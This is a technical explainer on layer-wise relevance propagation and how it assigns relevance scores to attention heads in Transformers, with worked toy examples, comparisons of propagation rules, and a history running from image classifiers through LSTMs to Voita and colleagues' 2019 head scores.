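# Layer-wise relevance propagation for attention heads in Transformers

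## Attention heads and what it means for one to contribute

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single decision of a neural network. It starts from the network's score for its answer and works backwards, layer by layer, dividing that score among the units that produced it. Each unit's share, called its relevance, can be positive or negative. Researchers first built LRP for image classifiers, to compute the relevance of every pixel. In a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, they can stop partway and read off the relevance of each attention head, one of the many small parallel units that move information between words.

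Even a modest model like BERT-base, a language model studied heavily in this field, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. With a trustworthy score for each head, an analyst could pick out the few worth a closer look. Whether LRP provides such scores depends on what "contribute" means, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a Transformer computes its output.

### From tokens to logits

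A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector (a list of numbers). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately.

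Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, which is called a residual connection. A token's vector at any depth is therefore its starting vector plus every update so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

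The final vector is a sum and the last multiplication is linear, so each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum with one term for every head in every layer, one for every feed-forward block and one for the starting vector. Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors by their own spread, complicates this a little because the scale depends on all the terms at once. Analysts usually treat the scale as a constant for the input at hand, so they can still write each logit as a sum of these terms.

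### The layer output as a sum over heads

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of the available tokens, and uses the results to average their values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the products from growing too large. The softmax converts the scaled products into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 for each updated token.

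A multi-head layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, each producing 64 numbers, then laid the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the whole by one output matrix. Written like that, the heads look fused together. They are not. Elhage and colleagues cut the output matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results gives exactly the same vector. In the notation that Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, use for their LRP scores:

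$$z_i^h=\sum_j A_{ij}^h\,W_V^h\,x_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_h W_O^h\,z_i^h$$

The vector $x_j$ represents token $j$ as it enters the layer, and $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when it updates token $i$. $W_V^h$ is the head's value matrix, and $W_O^h$ is its block of the output matrix. In the second equation, each head adds a separate vector to the layer's output, which makes it possible to score each head separately.

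In the first equation, a head contributes through two routes. Queries and keys set the weights $A_{ij}^h$, which determine where information comes from. The value path, through $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, determines how the head transforms that information. A score based on only one of these routes can be badly wrong.

### Three tokens and two heads

A toy model has a single attention layer, no feed-forward block and no normalisation. Its input is the three tokens "Paris is in", with the two-entry vectors (4, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "is" and (1, 1) for "in". The model updates the last token's vector and uses it to score two candidates. The logit for "France" is the first entry of the updated vector, and the logit for "Europe" is the second.

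Head 1 has a sharp attention pattern, with weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 on the three tokens. Its value matrix is (0, 0.2), which gives the tokens values of 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Hence

$$z^1 = 0.05\times 0 + 0.90\times 0.2 + 0.05\times 0.2 = 0.19$$

and its output block, (1, 0), turns this into the vector (0.19, 0).

Head 2 spreads its weights almost evenly: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its value matrix is (1, 0), so the values are 4, 0 and 1, and

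$$z^2 = 0.4\times 4 + 0.3\times 0 + 0.3\times 1 = 1.9$$

Its output block, (1, 0.5), turns this into (1.9, 0.95).

| Source | Largest attention weight | Added to "France" | Added to "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Residual connection | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total logit | – | 3.09 | 1.95 |

The model answers "France", and the head with the unfocused pattern contributes ten times as much to that answer as the head with the sharp one. The same arithmetic can also split each head's term by source token, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does for real models. Head 2's 1.9 consists of 1.6 from "Paris" and 0.3 from "in".

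Head 1 added little here because its values were small. Suppose its values were ten times larger and its output block were (0, 1). It would then add the vector (0, 1.9), which is nearly as long as head 2's but contributes nothing to "France" because it is perpendicular to that word's direction. It would also raise "Europe" to 3.85, above the 2.9 left for "France", and so change the answer. A head's contribution is therefore always relative to a chosen logit, and a head that scores zero for one word may still make another word win.

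### Attention weight and contribution in trained models

This matters in practice because large attention weights do not always come with large values. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and measured the length of the vector that each token passes through a head, before and after multiplying by the attention weight. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, a marker between stretches of text, but that changing those weights barely affected the model's predictions. For this token, the attention weight and the vector's length before weighting had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to multiply short vectors and the two largely cancelled. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such pattern.

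*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, too, tokens with low attention weights can have much longer value vectors. In its example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes more than a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that a vector's length ignores its direction and can be dominated by a few very large entries. The relevant direction for a head's effect on an answer is the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, multiply the head's output by that row. In their example, the answer to a question is "Yuki" and the clue mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts an attention weight of 0.30 on the clue but contributes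 about 0 to the logit of "Yuki", while another puts a weight of only 0.08 on the clue and contributes 1.3.

To test whether the extra multiplication finds heads that matter more, Gema and colleagues ranked heads by contribution and by attention weight alone, keeping the rest of the scoring unchanged. They then disabled the top 50 heads in each ranking and measured how closely the wording of the model's answers still matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-32B, the score fell to 0.077 with the contribution ranking and to 0.346 with the attention ranking. The two rankings did about equally well in two of the six models, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention ranking did more damage at both 20 and 50 heads. Attention weights therefore help identify which heads matter, but an analyst cannot tell in advance for which models they will give a misleading ranking.

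Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, had found much the same with LRP in a translation model. A head's relevance agreed reasonably well with its average largest attention weight. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which an analyst going by that weight would have missed because the head's attention was spread out.

### Four things a head score can measure

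The literature uses "importance" for at least four quantities.

**Attention weight** describes where a head gathers information. In the toy model it favours head 1, by 0.90 to 0.40.

**Gradient sensitivity** describes how fast the model's result would change if the head's output changed slightly. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, attach a multiplier $\xi_h$ to each head, normally equal to 1, and take the derivative of the model's loss (its training error) with respect to it:

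$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathbb{E}_x$ an average over inputs. One forward and one backward pass per batch of data yield the scores of all heads together, which explains the measure's long life. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied it to a model with 66 billion parameters, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) still builds on it, while pointing out that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores.

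**Effect of removal** is the change in the result from removing the head. Michel and colleagues set $\xi_h$ to 0, while others replace the head's output with an average value, and the measured effect can depend on this choice. Removal is the most direct of the four measures but also the slowest, because each head needs at least one separate run. It can also understate the contribution of a head whose work another head duplicates.

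**A share of the output** is the part of the logit that an accounting scheme assigns to the head, with all the parts adding up to the whole logit. LRP computes this kind of contribution. In the toy model, the logit is 3.09, of which head 1 gets 0.19 and head 2 gets 1.9.

In the toy model, the last three measures agree if one takes the derivative of the "France" logit instead of the loss. Removing head 2 lowers that logit by 1.9, and the derivative with respect to the head's multiplier is also 1.9. The measures agree because the only operation after the heads is addition. In a deep model, a head's output also enters every later layer, where it shifts attention weights and passes through non-linear functions. Gema and colleagues count only the direct path from a head to the logit, an approximation they expect to be more accurate near the top of the network. They compared their ten best heads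 with the ten best according to activation patching, which replaces internal values and records the change in output. The lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

LRP is also meant to follow the indirect paths, which requires more than addition. Suppose that a later step multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. Removing either factor lowers the result by 6, so the two removal effects add up to 12. The derivative with respect to a multiplier on either factor is also 6, so the derivatives add up to 12 too. If the contributions must total exactly 6, the multiplication gives no reason to prefer an even split over assigning all 6 to one factor. LRP settles such cases with propagation rules, which are formulas that divide a unit's relevance among its inputs. An attention head multiplies weights by values, so the problem arises in every layer.

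### One prediction or an average over many

The numbers in the toy example are for one prompt and one answer. Most published head scores are averages over a dataset, and the choices made in computing these averages can change how the heads rank.

The main difficulty is handling the sign of a head's contribution. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a head in a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit is already present in a column, the head lowers that digit's logit for the column's other cells and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. Lowering the logit of an illegal move is useful, but it counts as a negative contribution to that logit. The way contributions are averaged also matters. If a head adds 2 to the chosen logit on half of the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average contribution is 0, its average absolute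 contribution is 2, and its average with negative values set to 0 is 1.

Michel and colleagues take absolute values, which they call crucial for keeping positive and negative cases from cancelling. Kahardipraja and colleagues add up relevance only over the entries of $z_i^h$ where it is positive. A head with +3 in one entry and −3 in another therefore scores 3, although its net share is 0. They report that this separates their groups of heads more clearly. That may be reason enough to use it for sorting heads, but the scores no longer add up to the logit.

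Averaging can also hide heads that matter on only a few inputs. A head that adds 5 to the logit on one input in a hundred, and nothing on the rest, has a mean contribution of 0.05. It would come near the bottom of most rankings, even though it might decide the answer on that one input.

The rest of the subject depends on two questions. The first is whether the output can be divided among heads so that the shares reflect the model's computation and not merely the analyst's choice of rule. The second is whether a few heads account for most of the output. Even in the toy model, the answer to the second depends on the denominator, since head 2 accounts for 61% of the "France" logit but 91% of what the two heads added to it.

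## Relevance propagation in image and recurrent networks, 2015 to 2017

A classifier that outputs a high score for "cat" does not indicate which parts of the picture led to that score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to give every pixel of a single image its own number $R_d$, so that the numbers roughly add up to the score:

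$$f(x)\approx\sum_d R_d$$

In this set-up, a positive score means the object is present and a negative score means it is absent. Positive relevance therefore marks a pixel as evidence for the object, and negative relevance marks it as evidence against.

Earlier explanations often relied on gradient sensitivity, which for images is the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel. Bach and colleagues objected that the derivative at a point is not directly related to the score at that point. For example, a classifier can give an image a very high score for "cat" even if a small change to any pixel would barely affect that score.

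In one test, they trained a classifier to separate image tiles containing a polygon from tiles that were empty or contained only circles. The classifier, an older type based on counts of local image features, received one label per tile and no information about where the shapes were. The relevance map still located the shapes, with positive values near polygons, weakly negative values near circles, and values close to zero in the empty background.

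### Conservation

The output neuron's relevance is the score itself. From there down, if $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the amount that goes from neuron $j$ to its input $i$, two conditions must hold:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j \qquad\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The first condition is that a neuron passes all of its relevance to its inputs. The second is that an input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Together they guarantee conservation, meaning the total relevance is the same in every layer, from the score down to the pixels. The relevance values in any layer are therefore shares of the score.

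Conservation is a weak requirement, however. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that spreading the score evenly over all the pixels would satisfy it, and so would giving all of the score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet, so the result depends on the propagation rule as well as on the network.

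### One neuron under several rules

A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function $g$:

$$z_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}+b_j \qquad\qquad x_j=g(z_j)$$

The basic rule gives each input relevance in proportion to its part of the sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias has weighted inputs of 6 and −2, which sum to 4. Its activation function, the rectifier (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with 0, so the output is also 4. If the neuron's relevance is 4, the basic rule assigns 6 to the first input and −2 to the second.

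LRP does not use the activation function $g$ when dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs. It passes the relevance of the neuron's output unchanged to the weighted sum, a step called the identity rule. Bach and colleagues reasoned that $g$ affects how much relevance the neuron receives from above, but not how the inputs should share it. They considered this sensible for functions such as the rectifier and the hyperbolic tangent, which never decrease and which map 0 to 0.

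The basic rule has two practical problems. The first is the bias. With a bias of 1, the neuron's output and relevance would both be 5, but the inputs would still get 6 and −2, and the missing 1 would stay with the bias. The second is division by a number close to zero. If the parts of the sum were 6 and −5.9, and the neuron still had a relevance of 4, the inputs would get 240 and −236. The ε-rule limits this by adding a small constant to the size of the denominator:

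$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With ε = 1, the extreme values shrink to about 21.8 and −21.5, but some relevance disappears. The inputs to the original neuron would get 4.8 and −1.6, which total only 3.2.

Other rules treat positive and negative parts differently. With $w^+$ standing for a weight whose negative values have been set to 0, the z+-rule is

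$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

and the γ-rule, a later addition, is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

With γ = 1, the positive weight of 3 counts as 6 and the negative weight stays at −2. The parts become 12 and −2, and the inputs get 12/10 and −2/10 of the relevance.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
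|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| z+-rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |

Under the basic rule, an input's contribution is exactly what it added to or subtracted from the sum. The ε-rule counts contributions the same way but gives less weight to neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. The z+-rule counts only supporting evidence and is meant for inputs that are never negative, such as the outputs of a rectifier. The γ-rule lies between the basic rule and the z+-rule. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule, and for non-negative inputs a very large γ gives the z+-rule. The right value of γ can't be derived from the network.

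Bach and colleagues also proposed a more general αβ-rule, which divides α times the relevance among the positive parts and β times the relevance among the negative parts, with α + β = 1. The z+-rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. With α = 2 and β = −1, the example neuron's inputs get 8 and −4. With α = β = 1/2, which Bach and colleagues used to illustrate conservation, both inputs get 2, even though the second one lowered the sum.

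Removing each input in turn does not decide between the two rules. Setting the first input to 0 makes the weighted sum −2 and lowers the output from 4 to 0, so its removal effect is 4. Setting the second to 0 raises the output from 4 to 6, so its removal effect is −2. The z+-rule matches the first effect and the basic rule matches the second. No rule that conserves relevance can match both, because the effects add up to 2 and the neuron's relevance is 4.

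Montavon and colleagues gave some of these rules a firmer basis, which they called deep Taylor decomposition. For each neuron, they look for a nearby "root point", a set of inputs at which its relevance would be zero, and then multiply each input's distance from that point by the slope there. The z+-rule follows if inputs are non-negative, biases are zero or negative, and the search for a root point changes only the inputs with positive weights. In the example, the search lowers the first input from 2 to 2/3, where the weighted sum reaches 0, and leaves the second input at 1. The first input gets 3 × (2 − 2/3) = 4, and the second gets 0 because it did not change. If the inputs can take any value and one chooses the nearest root point, relevance is instead proportional to the squared weights, which gives about 2.77 and 1.23. Deep Taylor decomposition still requires a choice, but choosing a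 reference point is easier to argue about than choosing a rule.

Analysts often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, describes applying the ε-rule (ε = 1) to the final layer of a tissue-image classifier and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers below. Two relevance maps of the same network can therefore differ solely because of the choice of rules and parameter values.

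### The problem of products

LRP soon spread from images to text. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to a convolutional network that classifies documents. Such a network still consists mostly of weighted sums, so the existing rules were enough. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state, were harder. The most common type at the time was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), whose central equations are

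$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t \qquad\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the network's memory after word $t$, $g_t$ is the new content from that word, and $h_t$ is the resulting state. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, with entries between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the memory to output. The network recomputes the gates at every step from the current word and the previous state.

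Bach and colleagues' rules apply directly when a neuron's value is a function of a sum with one term for each input. A gate multiplied by a signal does not fit that description. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, and the product has relevance 2. There are at least three ways to divide it:

- All of it goes to the signal, so the gate gets 0 and the signal 2.
- Each gets half, so both get 1.
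- Each gets a share in proportion to its size, so the gate gets 0.5/4.5 of the relevance, or about 0.22, and the signal gets about 1.78.

All three conserve relevance. None gives the gate a negative share, although one could argue that a gate value of 0.5 removes half the signal.

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) assigned all the relevance of the product of a gate and a signal to the signal, and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, since a more open gate makes the product larger, and a larger product usually gets more relevance from the layer above. In effect, the rule treats the gate's value as a fixed weight. The drawback is that a word that acted only by opening or closing a gate receives no relevance for doing so.

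*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) splits relevance between the gate and the signal in proportion to their values. This is an odd basis, because it divides by their sum, which appears nowhere in the network's computation. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4, the sum is 4.5 and the gate's share is 11%. Multiplying the signal by 10 and dividing the next weight by 10 would leave the network's output unchanged, but the gate's share would fall to about 1%. Negative signals cause a worse problem, because the shares can be much larger than the relevance being split. For a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the sum is 0.1. If the product, −0.2, has a relevance of −0.2, the gate gets −1 and the signal gets 0.8.

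Any rule that gives relevance to a gate also has to pass it down through the gate's sigmoid activation function. Unlike the rectifier, the sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so the gate in the example, with its value of 0.5, has a weighted sum of exactly 0. The basic rule would have to divide by that sum. Giving all the relevance to the signal avoids the division by zero.

### Sentiment in LSTMs

Arras and colleagues tested their rule on an existing bidirectional LSTM that sorted movie reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The model was small, with 60-dimensional word vectors. It classified 46.3% of full sentences correctly, and 82.9% when the only choices were positive and negative. They compared their rule with sensitivity analysis, which scores each word by its squared partial derivatives and so never gives a negative score.

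Sensitivity analysis and LRP differed clearly in the words they ranked as most relevant to the class "very positive" across all 2,210 test sentences. Sensitivity analysis put "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" in its top ten. LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "polished", but also "screen" and "wall", and its lowest-ranked words included "forgettable" and "overblown". LRP also gave negations a sign that depended on the words that followed. For the class "very negative", "not" had positive relevance before "good" and negative relevance before "horrible". The rule assigns no relevance to the gates, so these scores must have reached "not" through the signals. At least part of the effect of negation in this model therefore lies outside the gates.

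To test whether the scores reflected the model's behaviour, Arras and colleagues took the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each by setting their vectors to zero. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the most relevant words first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance first and measured how quickly accuracy rose. LRP had the larger effect in both cases. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences, because its lowest scores mark words that hardly matter rather than words that count against the right answer.

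One variant returns the relevance absorbed by biases to the inputs, so that the total is conserved exactly. It did slightly worse than the version that discards this relevance. Exact conservation makes relevance easier to interpret as a share of the score, but it did not improve the ranking of words here.

The experiment supports LRP over a weak competitor, but it does not compare ways of treating gates. Arras, Osman and colleagues made that comparison two years later in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019). They trained tiny LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden at random positions in a sequence. Only those two numbers affect the correct result, so an explanation should assign all the relevance to them. They also repeated the deletion test on the sentiment model, removing up to three words per sentence. In the last column of the table, 0 is the effect of deleting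 words at random, and 100 is the effect of deleting them in order of how much each word's removal changes the model's probability.

| Rule for the gate | Relevance on the two numbers, addition | Relevance on the two numbers, subtraction | Effect of deleting the most relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 97 |
| Half each | 54.1% | 42.3% | −3 |
| In proportion | 18.1% | 15.0% | 15 |

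The test sequences had 13 or 14 positions, so spreading relevance evenly across them would put about 15% on the two numbers. The proportional rule did little better. On real sentences, the equal split was no better than chance. Taking absolute values in the proportional rule removes the problem with negative signals, but it did not help. This version put 18% of the relevance on the two numbers in the addition task and scored −1 in the deletion test.

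This is strong evidence for giving all the relevance to the signal. However, the adding task usually includes markers that show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left them out of their 2019 version because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. That was reasonable, but one would expect a marker to act through a gate. The task therefore shows that the rule traces content correctly, but not how much relevance an input should get for controlling the flow of content. The rule still became popular, and *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gives LSTM gates no relevance.

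### Translation with attention

Ding and colleagues took LRP to a network that already contained attention, though not yet in the multi-head form of the Transformer. Their model translated Chinese into English. A recurrent encoder read the Chinese sentence in both directions and produced a state $h_i$ for each word. Before writing English word $j$, the decoder formed a weighted average of these states:

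$$c_j=\sum_i \alpha_{j,i}\,h_i$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{j,i}$ were the usual way to look inside such a model, but they only link Chinese words to English ones. Ding and colleagues wanted to measure how much each Chinese word, and each English word already written, contributed to any internal vector they chose. They therefore started LRP from the entries of that vector instead of from an output score, and added up the relevance that each word received. These totals don't measure each word's share of the model's score for a particular translation, because an entry can be large and still have little effect on which word the model chooses.

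Ding and colleagues trained the model on 1.25 million sentence pairs and examined individual translations, most of them faulty. In one, the model wrote "the history of the history of the history of the americans". When they traced one of the repetitions of "history", they found relevance not only in the Chinese words for "Americans" and "history" but also in the English "the" just before it. They concluded that the repetition came partly from the model's own earlier output and not only from misplaced attention. In another sentence, the model omitted the Chinese word for "not" and so reversed the meaning. Both attention and relevance ranked that word as the most important one at the position where the model wrote "about", so high relevance did not guarantee that a word would be translated. Ding and colleagues suggest that the preceding words "will talk" may have led the model to write "about".

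These cases are fair evidence that attention weights miss the influence of the English words already written, but much weaker evidence that the relevance scores are accurate. Ding and colleagues did not test the scores by deleting words, and they compared LRP only with attention weights. Arras and colleagues noted in 2019 that the only validation had been visual. Ding and colleagues also handled the gates in the translation model's recurrent units with the proportional rule, which later performed very badly in LSTMs.

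Ding and colleagues give rules for matrix multiplication, entry-by-entry multiplication and taking a maximum, but they do not state which one covers attention. In the equation for $c_j$, the network computes both the weight $\alpha_{j,i}$ and the state $h_i$, so this step is again a product of two computed values. If the attention weights count as the fixed coefficients of a weighted sum, all the relevance goes to the states. If the step counts as entry-by-entry multiplication, the proportional rule gives the weights a share, which would be 90% for a weight of 0.9 and a state entry of 0.1.

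The definitions in the paper favour the first reading, in which no relevance flows into the attention weights. Ding and colleagues list the words that can receive relevance from $c_j$, and all of them are Chinese. The attention weights also depend on the decoder's previous state, and through it on the English words written so far. If relevance flowed into the weights, some of it would reach those English words. But the definitions require the Chinese words alone to account for all of $c_j$. This is an inference from the definitions, since the paper gives no explicit rule for attention weights.

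The point mattered little while attention was one component of a recurrent network. A Transformer, however, repeats this product in every head of every layer. As late as 2020, *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* described the original form of LRP as not directly applicable to attention layers.

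## The first relevance scores for attention heads, 2019

That verdict came from three researchers who had already tried LRP on a Transformer. In 2019, Voita and colleagues had used it to score attention heads, with rules from Ding and colleagues' recurrent translation model. Earlier work had mostly assigned relevance to pixels or words, one decision at a time. Voita and colleagues assigned it to parts of the network and averaged it over many decisions to give each head a single score.

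Voita and colleagues wanted to know how much a translation depends on individual heads, and whether the important heads have recognisable roles. Previous studies had looked at the average or maximum attention weights over all heads, which hides any differences between heads.

### The models

The original Transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder, like the recurrent model of Ding and colleagues, but it used attention within each half as well as between them. It therefore had three kinds of attention head. Encoder heads move information between source tokens, decoder heads move it between translation tokens, and decoder-encoder heads move it from the source to the translation. The relevance analysis covers only the encoder heads.

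Voita and colleagues used the standard "base" configuration, which has six encoder layers of eight heads each, or 48 encoder heads. They trained one model each to translate from English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs per model from WMT, a series of public translation competitions. They trained another English-Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. The WMT sentences average 24 tokens, compared with 8 for the subtitles.

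### From a logit to a head score

For each token of the translation, the calculation starts from the top-1 logit, the logit of the token the model ranks highest. Relevance then flows down through the decoder, enters the encoder through the decoder-encoder heads, and stops at the encoder layer of interest.

For weighted sums, Voita and colleagues use the basic rule without a bias. For products, they use the proportional rule that Ding and colleagues applied to gates. If $w_{u\to v}$ is the fraction of neuron $v$'s relevance that goes to its input $u$, the proportional rule is

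$$w_{u\to v}=\frac{u}{\sum_{u'}u'}\quad\text{if}\quad v=\prod_{u'}u'$$

In a small example of how this produces a score for a head, a layer has two heads and a token's vector has two entries. The layers above have assigned relevance 2 to the first entry and 1 to the second. Each entry is the sum of what the two heads and the residual connection contribute.

| Source | Added to entry 1 | Relevance from entry 1 | Added to entry 2 | Relevance from entry 2 | Total relevance |
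|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Residual connection | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Head 1 added three times as much as head 2 to the entry with more relevance, but its score is a fifth of head 2's. Head 1 also pushed the second entry in the wrong direction, which cancelled most of its positive relevance.

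In a real model, each head outputs 64 numbers for every source token, and the head's relevance for one prediction is the sum over its neurons. Voita and colleagues then normalise over the heads in the layer and average over all generation steps in a development set, a collection of sentences kept out of training. A generation step is the choice of one token. If $R_h(t)$ is the raw relevance of head $h$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps, the final score is

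$$\bar R_h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_h(t)}{\sum_{h'}R_{h'}(t)}$$

In the example, the two heads get 17% and 83%. These percentages no longer include the residual connection, which received half of all the relevance.

The paper describes the normalisation only in words. The simplest reading is that each score is divided by the sum of the scores, but dividing by the sum of their absolute values would give different results when some heads have negative relevance. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and −1 become 100%, 50% and −50% with the first method, but 50%, 25% and −25% with the second. The instructions for the code that Voita, Talbot and colleagues released do not resolve the ambiguity, because they explain how to reproduce the pruning experiments but not the relevance scores.

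Normalising each step before averaging also gives every step the same influence. Suppose two heads have relevance 3.0 and 1.0 at one step, and 0.1 and 0.3 at the next. Their shares are 75% and 25%, then 25% and 75%, so both heads average 50%. Adding up the raw relevance first would give about 70% and 30%. For the same reason, the size of the starting logit does not affect the average.

This is a problem for an encoder because its influence varies from step to step. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* later reported that, in an English-French model, the source sentence's share of the relevance tends to fall as the translation gets longer and drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token. That study used a different propagation rule, so its exact shares do not apply here. But if the same pattern holds, the 2019 scores give full weight to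 steps at which the encoder heads had rather little influence on the output.

Relevance is computed from the top-1 logit, which belongs to the word the model scores highest, whether or not that word is a good translation. A head that helps produce a mistake therefore gets positive relevance for it.

### What the formulas leave open

Like Ding and colleagues, Voita and colleagues ignore activation functions when they pass relevance down. In the feed-forward blocks, which use the rectifier, this is the ordinary LRP treatment.

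Suppose that every neuron $j$ in one layer has relevance equal to its output $x_j$ times the derivative of the logit $f$ with respect to that output. This is true of the logit itself, whose relevance is $f\times 1$. For a rectifier neuron that is switched on and has no bias, the output $x_j$ equals the weighted sum $z_j$. The basic rule therefore gives an input $i$

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

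where the sum runs over the neurons that are switched on. The same relationship then holds one layer further down, and so on. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* notes this equivalence between the basic rule and a method called Gradient×Input, and adds that the method explains deep networks poorly because their gradients are often noisy.

Because of this equivalence, the two rival measures for attention heads from 2019 are more similar than they appear. Michel and colleagues multiply a head's output by the gradient of the loss and take the absolute value. In a network made only of weighted sums and rectifiers, a head's relevance is its output multiplied by the gradient of the logit, with the sign kept.

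Gradient×Input and the proportional rule give different results for products. When a step multiplies 2 by 3, Gradient×Input assigns 6 to each factor, while the proportional rule assigns 2.4 and 3.6, which at least add up to the product. For the product of attention weights and values, the appendix leaves the same choice open as the paper by Ding and colleagues: the weights can count as fixed coefficients, or they can take a share of the relevance. In the second case, some relevance would also have to pass through the softmax that produced the weights, but the appendix gives no formula for softmax or for layer normalisation. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, three of the same researchers acknowledge that the earlier paper described only the original LRP rules, and they explain how to handle both operations.

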